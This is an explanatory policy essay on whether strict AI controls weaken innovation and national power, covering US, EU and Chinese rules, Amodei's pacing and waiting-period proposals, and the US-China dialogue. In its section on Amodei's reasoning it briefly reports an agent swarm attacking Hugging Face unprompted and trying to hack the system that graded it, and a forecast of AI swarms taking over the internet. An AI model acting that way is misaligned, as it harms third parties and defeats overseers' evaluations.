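# Strict AI controls, innovation and the balance of power, and whether sharing access to safe AI answers the objection

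## The dispute and the terms it uses

Governments, AI companies and researchers disagree about whether binding limits on the most capable AI models would make the world safer. Supporters of limits want to prevent people from losing control of AI systems or using them for mass harm. Both sides usually accept these *safety goals*. The common objection is that a country that restrains its own developers slows them down, so less careful developers elsewhere overtake them. Some proposals for an international treaty answer this objection by offering countries that accept the limits access to AI systems that the parties consider safe.

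US President Donald Trump puts the objection most bluntly. He opposes calls to slow AI development because he thinks the United States must not lose its lead over China, and *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports his remark that "whoever wins AI wins". Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, favours controls but accepts part of the objection. He wants development to go slowly enough for safety work to keep up, but warns that Chinese projects could move ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, says that calls for a slowdown or a moratorium frequently meet this kind of reply.

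### Four claims

The objection consists of three linked claims, any of which could be false while the others are true. The offer to share access adds a fourth claim.

1. Strict controls reduce innovation in the country that adopts them.
2. Reduced innovation in that country shifts power to its rivals.
3. That shift makes AI less safe.
4. Shared access to safe systems weakens the motive to race.

*Strict controls* are binding rules that can delay or block the training or release of an AI model. Examples include licences, waiting periods, capability thresholds and limits on *compute*, the processing power (and therefore the advanced chips) needed to train and run a model. Most of the argument concerns *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far.

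"Innovation" in the first claim can mean faster growth in the capability of frontier models, more new companies and products, or wider use of AI across the economy. A rule that binds only a handful of frontier developers might slow the first and have little effect on the other two.

"Power" in the second claim is also ambiguous. A country can gain influence by building the best model or by supplying the models that most people use. Kumari, drawing on reporting by *Fortune*, notes that American companies remain months ahead in performance, while Chinese open models made up 41 per cent of downloads last year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. People can therefore disagree about who gained power that year, depending on whether they measure it by performance or by adoption.

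Defenders of the third claim give two reasons why the shift in power is dangerous. One is that the rival takes less care. The other is that a close race makes everyone take less care, including the country that used to be comfortably ahead. These reasons require different evidence. Controls also reduce some risks directly, so even if all three claims are true, the objection succeeds only if the harm from the shift in power is larger than that direct benefit.

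The fourth claim concerns what a country loses by coming second, and it does not dispute the first three. A government that wants better medicine and higher productivity could get much of that from someone else's model, so a credible promise of access should make it less anxious about limits. But a shared system offers little to a government that wants military superiority. Chatham House describes the prize in the US-China race as an advantage that rivals could not match, and a country would lose that advantage by sharing it. How far access answers the objection therefore depends on which motive drives the race.

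### The lead, and who the rule binds

A country's *lead* is the time by which its best models precede equally capable models from another country. A little arithmetic shows why the reach of a rule matters so much. Suppose country A leads country B by L months, and a rule costs A a delay of a months and B a delay of b months. The new lead is then

L − a + b.

If A alone adopts the rule, b is zero and the lead shrinks by the whole delay. With a lead of eight months (an invented figure), a six-month delay leaves A two months ahead, and a ten-month delay puts it two months behind. If both countries adopt the rule and lose the same amount of time, the lead stays at eight months however long the delay. The second claim is therefore mainly about rules that one country, or one group of allies, adopts alone. Against a rule that binds all the leading countries, the objector has to argue something else,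 usually that the rival will not sign or will sign and cheat. In Kumari's account, Amodei wants any global agreement either to have strong verification or to be narrow enough that cheating would not bring an existential military advantage.

The arithmetic assumes that B's progress does not depend on A's, which is doubtful because followers learn from leaders. They can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one (*distillation*) or build on *open weights*, the learned parameters of a model that its developer has published for anyone to download. Where B relies on such help, slowing A also slows B somewhat, so even a rule adopted by A alone reduces A's lead by less than the formula suggests.

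*Pacing* means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei has said explicitly that it does not mean halting training. In the formula's terms, he wants the democracies to use some of L for safety work while enlarging L by increasing b. He would increase b through *export controls*, which are government limits on selling chips, chipmaking equipment or models abroad. Amodei believes that tighter controls, with better protection against smuggling and theft, could widen the American lead over the next three to five years.

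Export controls can also backfire. CeSIA's *International Governance*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, reports that under American export controls on satellite technology in the 1990s, the US share of the market fell from 73 to 25 per cent in a decade, while China's own development sped up. Export controls restrain the rival but leave developers at home free to train what they like, so a person can consistently support them and oppose strict controls, as many American politicians do.

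Some rules fall between purely national rules and common ones. A large market can export its rules, because companies often find it cheaper to follow one global standard than to make two products. CeSIA describes this "Brussels effect" as a way for European law to shape AI far beyond Europe. Chatham House finds that the effect has not yet appeared in AI, and that many countries that might have copied the EU have turned away from hard regulation or towards deals with Washington and Beijing. For now, it seems safer to treat EU rules as the rules of one market.

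### What a control can do

The word "regulation" covers at least four kinds of control, which differ a great deal in how long they could delay a developer. People on both sides talk about them as if they were one thing.

*Disclosure duties* make a company publish its safety plans or report accidents. They take staff time and reduce secrecy, but they do not stop any model, so they are not strict controls in the sense used here. The lightest version is only a request. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that Democratic committee leaders in the House of Representatives have asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detection.

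*Tests before release* are strict only if a bad result can keep the model from being released. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed enforceable safety standards with independent audits before release. A developer could keep training the model and using it internally while it waited for the audit.

*Limits on training* apply earlier, while the model is still inside the company. Amodei wants them because an unreleased model can also go wrong or be stolen. In *AI*, a newsletter account of Amodei's November essay, Parekh (2026) explains that a government agency could block a training run as well as a release. In September Amodei had suggested triggering a limit with either a cap on the compute used for capabilities research or a *capability threshold*, which blocks a model that can do certain things until its safeguards match those abilities.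 He now prefers the threshold because it rewards a developer for making the model safer. Parekh thinks the result comes close to a licence to train, which seems a fair reading.

The same essay proposes a legal "speed limit" on AI systems that help build their successors, and Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself. Hours after Amodei published, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They named no government role or enforcement, so their proposal relies on voluntary restraint.

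*Bans* forbid a whole class of system. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and "ban artificial superintelligence". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for measures ranging from compulsory kill switches to such bans.

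Evidence about one kind of control is a poor guide to the effects of another. Finding that reporting duties impose almost no burden would not be a reason to think the same of a training licence, and a study of a ban would not show that audits are ruinous.

### What sharing access can mean

An *access provision* is a clause in an agreement that lets participants use AI systems the parties consider safe, usually on condition that they accept limits. A 2023 open letter in favour of an AI treaty pairs access with limits in this way. *Benefit sharing* is the wider practice of giving other countries AI resources, the use of AI systems or a share of the profits. CeSIA imagines an international body that might manage a fund for AI development assistance and help with technology transfers. A country could receive all of this without promising anything in return, in which case the sharing would not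 help hold it to an agreement.

The technical form of access matters as much as the legal one. An *API*, an interface to a model that stays on its provider's computers, lets outsiders use the system while the provider watches for misuse and can cut them off. This conditional access helps with enforcement but is unattractive to a country that fears dependence. With open weights, the recipient can run and adapt the model as it likes, and nobody can recall it. Under either arrangement, the parties may set a *capability ceiling*, a limit on how capable a shared model may be. A low ceiling is safer but makes the offer less attractive to a government deciding whether to stay out of the race.

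### Rules at the start of December 2026

The European Union has the strongest powers on paper. Since August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them, fine their providers and, as a last resort, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. The EU has delayed the Act's separate duties for high-risk uses. Most major AI companies have agreed to follow a code of practice that explains how to comply with the Act, but Chatham House stresses that the code is non-binding and open to political pressure.

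In the United States, the states have acted first. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). National Law Review lists California, New York, Illinois, Colorado and Texas as the states whose AI laws will probably continue to set the baseline for companies.

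The main federal instrument for frontier developers is a promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.) The Associated Press describes the accord as voluntary in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

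China regulates AI services when they reach the public. Since 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the internet regulator. Neither these measures nor the laws of the EU and California require developers to get a licence before training a frontier model. Many of the controls in dispute are still proposals.

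The American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress, which will write any new federal AI laws. They won at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will lack the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster and the two-thirds majority in each chamber needed to override a veto, and Trump keeps the veto until January 2029. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) adds that the election rescinds none of his executive orders on AI, including one from June that directs officials to develop a voluntary framework with frontier AI developers.

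The clearest effect so far is on the states. In June, a bipartisan House proposal would have let federal law override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). National Law Review now considers such an override far less likely, because Democrats mostly want federal rules to be a minimum that states may exceed. Representative Lori Trahan is revising her FRONTIER Act to take this approach. The new version would displace only weaker state laws and add audits for AI systems that help build new models, according to a *Politico* report that Lau and colleagues cite.

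Congress may well restrain China's AI developers before America's, because export controls have better prospects than domestic rules. House leaders of both parties support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposed version would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them.

### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. Later that month, when Xi Jinping visited Washington, both sides announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater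 Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two official texts side by side. They match closely, except that the American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI". Neither text limits any AI model or promises anyone access.

Much depends on details that the announcement left open. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天, listed the questions for the November round: what counts as a major risk, which incidents a government must report and how quickly, and what happens if it fails to report them. Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

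Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans must take part in any military decision that uses AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Bessent also said that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The governments had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN).

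All this falls short of a common rule. At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told reporters before the meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

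## The case that strict controls cost safety

Trump's words in Shenzhen fit a position that his administration has held since January 2025. As one of his first acts he rescinded an order by President Biden that had made AI companies report basic safety information. Six months later the White House published its AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race". Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real* quotes the plan's central reason, that the country with the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards" and gain economically and militarily. (The Newswire itself thinks the idea of a race is mistaken.)

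Vice President JD Vance applied this reasoning to safety, warning that if America paused to work on it, "we could find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI controlled by the People's Republic of China. He also criticised Europe's strict rules at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, where the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration, according to the United States Institute of Peace. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth compared the risks directly when he ordered the armed forces to adopt AI: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it.) Most politicians who raise this objection don't state that comparison, although the objection depends on it.

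In September 2026 Amodei called for a slower pace, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed with him. House Speaker Mike Johnson replied that Congress could not impose a moratorium "because China will overlap us", according to TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. Trump called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). At the United Nations he compared people who warn about AI to those who had predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. Bessent went furthest, saying "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", according to Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*.

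Politicians in both parties fear losing to China. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has warned that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere".

None of these politicians opposes every control. Trump told CBS that "we can put guardrails" on AI. Senator Ted Cruz said in May 2025 that America should out-innovate China and not "saddle AI developers with European style regulations". By September 2026 he was calling AI's dangers "scary stuff" and hoping to advance a bill by Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar that would make developers test their models with government experts for nuclear and biological dangers. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* describes the bill as a bipartisan effort. Cruz seems to oppose broad regulation, but he can accept a narrow test for a specific danger.

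The objection draws on four arguments, which count against different kinds of rule.

### Benefits that arrive late

AI could speed up medical research and raise productivity, so delaying it also harms people. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (2025), Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, point to faster science, better health care and stronger cyber defence as benefits that AI already brings. *Innovation Can’t Win*, a late-2024 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Meta restricted the vision features of its Llama 3 model in the EU, and that Apple delayed AI features there because it was unsure what the rules required.

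The size of the loss depends on how many later models a delay sets back. If a rule delays every later model by d months, and the benefits of AI eventually level off at B per month, the total loss over time is d × B. A three-month delay therefore loses the equivalent of three months of the benefits of mature AI, however slowly those benefits build up. Supporters of the rule have to show that it reduces the chance of a catastrophe by enough to justify that loss.

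They will find this harder if catastrophe looks remote, as it did to McBride and Thierer, who thought in January 2025 that AI was unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats. That judgement looks weaker now. The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic described five cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development.

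The argument holds only if the controls delay products that help people. A ban or a long pause in training probably would, because it sets back everything that comes later. A duty to report accidents would hardly delay them at all. Limits on frontier training fall in between, since hospitals could keep using existing models until the next one is ready. DeepLearning.AI would rather restrict harmful applications than the underlying technology, but a badly written rule on medical applications could delay treatment more directly than a limit on training would.

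### A rival that does not wait

If America slows down and China does not, China may take the lead and gain the power to write the rules. McBride and Thierer think other nations would use any new American limits to catch up or "potentially even race ahead". They write that China already builds telecommunications networks, data centres and cloud services in poorer countries. A government that runs its public services on Chinese systems will probably adopt Chinese technical standards too, and the United States will have little influence over that decision.

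Supporters of this objection think that the leading country has the best means of making AI safe, and that a country loses those means if it falls behind. It can no longer set standards that others follow. Its officials can order tests of domestic models but not of the more capable foreign ones. It also gets less warning of new dangers.

The American response to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, shows the value of early warning. Anthropic withheld the model from general release in April 2026, and that month Bessent met the heads of large banks to discuss its risks. The Treasury now oversees Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that coordinates efforts to find software vulnerabilities and distribute fixes, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. If a Chinese laboratory had built the first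 such model and published its weights, the banks would have had no time to prepare before others could use it. Bessent fears a similar outcome. In an interview with Axios, summarised by the Arabic-language site El Balad, he warned of Chinese models with 80 or 90 per cent of American capabilities, no safeguards and users anywhere in the world.

The argument assumes that the rival will keep going while America waits, and that the rival is the more dangerous country to have in front. Bessent takes the second assumption for granted. "It does matter whether the good guys or the bad guys have this," he told a House committee, as reported in Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. The argument is strongest against a national rule that delays development by months, such as a pause or a slow licensing system. Even Amodei accepts it as a reason against a full pause.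 In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Disclosure duties take too little time to matter here, and a rule that China also obeys would not give China an advantage.

In the Mythos case, the banks got their warning because a company that was ahead chose to hold a model back. But a lead makes the world safer only if someone uses part of it for safety, and Hegseth's comparison leaves little room for that. Johnson would leave the choice to the companies. "If they want to slow it down, they should," he said, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). Bessent adds legal liability, which he considers the best safeguard because it makes developers pay for the harm they cause. Their case that leadership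 brings safety therefore relies on companies restraining themselves during a race.

### Rules that large firms can afford

*Regulatory capture* happens when companies shape the rules that govern them for their own advantage. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), from the partisan blog Freedom Bunker, reports the remark with approval. Bessent made a similar accusation in Congress, saying that letting the large laboratories capture regulation "will stop innovation".

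Strict controls can favor large companies even when no one acts in bad faith, because much of the cost of obeying a rule is fixed. An audit costing $5 million (an invented figure) would take half the budget of a $10 million start-up and a thousandth of the budget of a $5 billion laboratory. If small developers give up or sell to large ones, a few companies end up controlling a powerful technology, and officials depend on those companies for expertise. People who fear concentrated power regard that as a safety problem in its own right.

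Defenders of open models also object that some duties are impossible for open developers to meet. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a "kill switch" for large models. A developer cannot switch off copies of open weights on other people's computers, so for open developers the requirement would have come close to a ban. The bill would also have made developers liable for unintended harms that their models helped to cause. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued in 2024 that open models are safer because outsiders can examine and improve them, while closed models escape public scrutiny. It thought a few technology giants were lobbying for licences to keep competitors out. It also cited a warning from Mistral, a French developer of open models, that the EU's AI Act "could kill our company".

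The fixed-cost argument holds only if the rule covers small firms, and a threshold can exempt them. SB 1047 would have applied only to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million to train. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, scales its audits to a company's revenue and resources. But a threshold protects a company only while it stays small, and a costly licence would still deter newcomers from trying to reach the frontier. A threshold also doesn't help a large open developer, which still could not comply.

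Trump and Sacks cannot both be right about who gains from regulation. Trump asked on 14 September when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks argues that the companies ask for rules because they expect to profit from them. Bessent's position is also in tension with the defence of open models. He wants more American open-source models to "push back against China" and opposes any liability exemption for AI laboratories, but critics of SB 1047 feared that developer liability, among other features of the bill, would damage open source.

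### Promises that bind one side

McBride and Thierer doubt that a treaty would restrain rival states. They think illiberal states are unlikely to join, because governments disagree about what a "safe" AI system is. If those states did join, inspectors would struggle to check their compliance. Nuclear weapons programmes are easier to monitor because they need components that are scarce, expensive or hard to move. Inspectors checking an AI treaty would probably need deep access to models, training data and code, which companies and governments guard closely. McBride and Thierer also expect countries to cheat once their security or prosperity is at stake.

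In that case the honest country loses as much of its lead as if it had adopted the rule alone. It may even be worse off, because it thinks its rival has slowed down too and sees no reason to hurry. MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar* reports that Representative Brett Guthrie, a Republican, finds it absurd to limit America and expect China to follow.

This argument depends on inspection failing, so it applies only to international limits that nobody can check. It is not a reason to oppose an agreement that sets no limits, or a national law, which Congress can repeal if China pulls ahead. McBride and Thierer themselves call dialogue on AI safety wise. Bessent's talks with China, which limit no AI model, are such a dialogue.

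McBride and Thierer go too far when they say that AI safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations". They cite China's refusal to sign a non-binding text on military AI. But the United States refused to sign in Paris, and neither country was among the more than 20 whose leaders called for binding safety measures in September 2026, according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*. If countries cheat when they feel threatened, a Chinese negotiator has the same reason to distrust Washington.

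Trump's complaint about a "globalist scheme" concerns who would be in charge. Better inspection would not satisfy him and might strengthen his objection, since foreign inspectors would need authority inside American companies.

### The proposed waiting period

All four arguments came up again after 30 November 2026, when Amodei asked Congress for his "speed limit" in the form of a waiting period. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, collects the industry's first reactions.

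Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, called the essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. He objected that Amodei wrote at length about keeping AI under control but said nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. He also thought that rules for frontier laboratories would let established companies write the law and keep new competitors out. His objection about officials is harder to dismiss if an agency can extend the wait, because a developer could not know how long it would last.

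Sacks raised a related worry in August, before Amodei proposed the wait. He called an earlier plan for government testing a "DMV for AI", after the American vehicle-licensing offices known for their queues, and predicted that "China's gonna win if we do this". His criticism applies better to the mandatory tests in Amodei's November plan than to the waiting period, because a fixed wait creates no queue.

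Freedom Bunker adds that the wait would be a large share of any laboratory's lead, because Amodei says that American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. The objection is weaker if every laboratory waits equally long after training each model, because the gaps between them stay the same. But Anthropic's own 14-day rule covers only models that advance the frontier. If Congress copied that wording, the objection would be justified, because the leader would have to wait while a company just behind it could continue.

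Chinese laboratories would not wait, so the American lead could shrink by up to three months with each generation of models. It would shrink by less if American developers kept making progress while they waited, using older models and human researchers.

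## The case that a country can regulate and keep its lead

Amodei knows that Chinese laboratories would ignore his waiting period. He thinks America can safely adopt it anyway, provided it also holds China back. Other writers support regulation because they reject the race as a guide to policy. Both believe a country can regulate its AI developers without making itself less secure, but their reasons are hard to combine, because Amodei's plan depends on the American lead being valuable, while critics of the race think politicians greatly exaggerate its value.

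### Slowing down within the lead

Amodei asked for more as the year went on. In June he wanted compulsory tests for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called on companies to improve their models more slowly.

Amodei gave two reasons. One was *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI models to build better AI models, which he said had sharply accelerated progress since about the summer. The other was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face unprompted and tried to hack the system grading them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. This is a personal forecast, and he offers no calculation to support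 it.

He saw little sense in a slowdown in 2023, because researchers could learn little about how AI goes wrong from models that weak. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can now study those behaviors. He believes an extra year or two of this work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps, which he says companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

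1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company lets outside experts work inside it with roughly the access of an employee. They check whether it keeps its safety promises, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this alone. Its evaluators were to have entry badges and company laptops, and to publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026). Anthropic could still black out passages that were sensitive for security, legal or commercial reasons.
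2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warns that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones as far as they can verify compliance. Qubit notes that Amodei himself sounds sceptical about this step.

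The evaluators matter most, because a company has little reason to trust a rival's promise to slow down unless someone inside the rival can confirm it.

Amodei wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. He wants to tighten export controls and stop Chinese companies from distilling American models without permission.

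Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) sets out the reasoning through two scenarios. In one, America has closed the loopholes in its chip controls, disrupted distillation and sped up the use of AI in democracies. The paper suggests that the first two measures might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the other, America has done nothing, Chinese companies have caught up or gone ahead, and authoritarian governments shape the rules. Anthropic expects a close race to make safety rules harder to pass, because companies would feel pressure to skip tests and governments would fear falling behind. It therefore sees the lead as what makes regulation feasible, whereas Trump sees regulation as a threat to the lead. The two scenarios illustrate the choice, but they can't show that tighter controls would produce such a lead.

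### The November proposals

The sequel turned the September plan into an outline for legislation. It would cover only companies at or near the frontier, as Parekh explains, and it has five principles:

1. A company assesses the risks each time it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, examine every frontier model. The government can block a release, internal use or training.
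3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A company observes the 60-to-90-day waiting period before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
5. Capability thresholds determine when a model may go further.

Amodei proposes a waiting period because it would be hard to write a law listing which AI development tasks models may not do. AI companies have for years used AI to write code that filters data, and nobody objects. At the other extreme, a model might one day build its successor, and that model the next, with no human involved or able to understand the process. With a waiting period, the law doesn't need to list the forbidden tasks between these extremes, because people have time to study each new model before it does any of that work.

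Amodei also wants federal law to leave states free to go further, and he would not let a company escape liability by showing that it had complied. thezvi agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and reports that Amodei backs three bills to tighten chip controls.

Anthropic has started with weaker measures of its own. Its 14-day wait exempts safety and security work. It has also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first large stage of training, from November until at least January. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and more than 100 others will follow. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic could drop them.

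People who want a much larger slowdown were unimpressed. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the September plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he revised the slower speed to 85 kilometres an hour.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, finds a waiting period promising but thinks 60 to 90 days is too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of that length would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He also disagrees with Amodei about thresholds and would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research. A cap would be easier to check, because inspectors can measure compute but need judgement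 to decide whether safeguards match a model's abilities. Lifland expects the government's decisions to block models to be contested because the science of assessing their risks is still immature.

The evaluators are already having difficulty getting full access and publishing what they find. According to thezvi, the laboratories have let them in but have not given them the full access that employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluator METR considered most informative in its study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The site is hostile to Anthropic, but the report fits what thezvi describes. If a friendly evaluator at a willing company cannot publish its best evidence, rivals will find it hard to rely on the result, and China would find it even harder.

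### Is the lead long enough?

Amodei estimates that America rarely leads China by more than 6 to 12 months, and he wants to give safety researchers an extra year or two. If America alone slowed down by that much, it would at best end up level with China. If its lead grew to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for, a one-year slowdown would leave America between level and a year ahead, but a two-year slowdown would use up even a 24-month lead. The plan therefore depends on export controls working well and soon, or on China slowing down too.

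His supporters and critics disagree about both numbers. The blogger thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei admits, especially if the question is whether China could go on to push the frontier itself. Lifland thinks making very advanced AI safe will take many years of slowdown, far more than any lead could cover, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He criticizes Amodei, fairly it seems, for promising to make the risks "very small" while hardly mentioning such an agreement. Nobody knows how long the safety work will take, but if Lifland is even roughly right, domestic rules and chip controls alone cannot provide enough time.

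### Holding a rival back while asking it to cooperate

Amodei wants America to restrain China's AI industry and also to coordinate with China on safety. Anthropic says the two go together, because talks are most likely to be productive when America has a large advantage.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, thinks a large advantage could provoke China instead. He cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or sabotage the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Beijing could see "a closing window" in a lead that Washington regards as a safety margin. This is speculation, but China is known to have milder ways to retaliate. NDTV points out that China can restrict the rare earths that American weapons need, and that American data centres depend on Chinese components.

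Recent events give some support to both sides. China's state-run *Global Times* dismissed the September essay as a "Cold War playbook", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). But that same month the two governments announced their dialogue and incident channel while American chip controls were in force, so the controls evidently do not prevent China from talking or sharing warnings.

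Binding limits would be harder to agree on. An equal slowdown would keep China in second place, a deal that looks worse the further behind it is. Relaxing export controls would be an obvious concession, but Amodei wants to keep them in place during the talks. His plan is probably compatible with exchanging information, but it makes it harder to persuade Beijing to accept a treaty.

Lifland would reverse the order. He wants America to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard for a deal. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, America would resume research as slowly as it could without losing, and only then work to slow China down. This avoids threatening China before the talks begin, but America would give up part of its lead for a pause that China might not match.

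### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic sells AI models, so a law that slowed its competitors or kept Chinese models at a distance could make it richer. The timing encouraged suspicion, as Amodei published his sequel 11 days after the company listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to Freedom Bunker. It quotes a critic who accused Anthropic of missing its own schedule and presenting the delay as moral restraint, so that the law would force competitors to wait for it to catch up. Parekh reports that the share price rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the news.

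But Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus in late October, as Freedom Bunker also reports, and explained it there as protection against the theft of its models. This shows that Anthropic did not invent the explanation for the essay, though it doesn't prove the explanation true.

The Newsmax opinion article *Trump Knows Confidence, Not Panic Will Win AI Race* (2026) argues that export controls benefit a few large American AI companies by leaving them more chips at lower prices, while American chipmakers lose the worldwide sales that pay for their next generation of products.

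Amodei replies that Anthropic has supported regulation even when this brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture. He adds that it has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its principles, and has said that it probably gave up much of a several-month lead by holding back the Mythos models. These are the company's own estimates. The blogger thezvi writes that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

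The details of the proposals are better evidence of the motives behind them than anyone's account. A company looking for easy legal protection would want federal law to override stricter state laws and compliance to shield it from lawsuits. Amodei opposes both. But his proposed waiting period would spare Anthropic the disadvantage of waiting alone. The charge of self-interest fits the export controls better, because they restrain Anthropic's Chinese competitors and do Anthropic little harm. None of this shows whether either policy would make AI safer.

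### Rejecting the race as a guide

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, disputes the idea that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He calls this idea the "Regulation Sacrifice". He asks whether deregulation gives a country the security its supporters promise, rather than whether the race is real or cooperation would be better. He argues that deregulation would provide that security only if three assumptions were true.

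The first is that a lead lasts. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in 13 months, so any advantage a country gains by dropping its safeguards soon disappears. However, a percentage gap in test scores doesn't measure how many months ahead a country is, and a short delay can wipe out a short lead.

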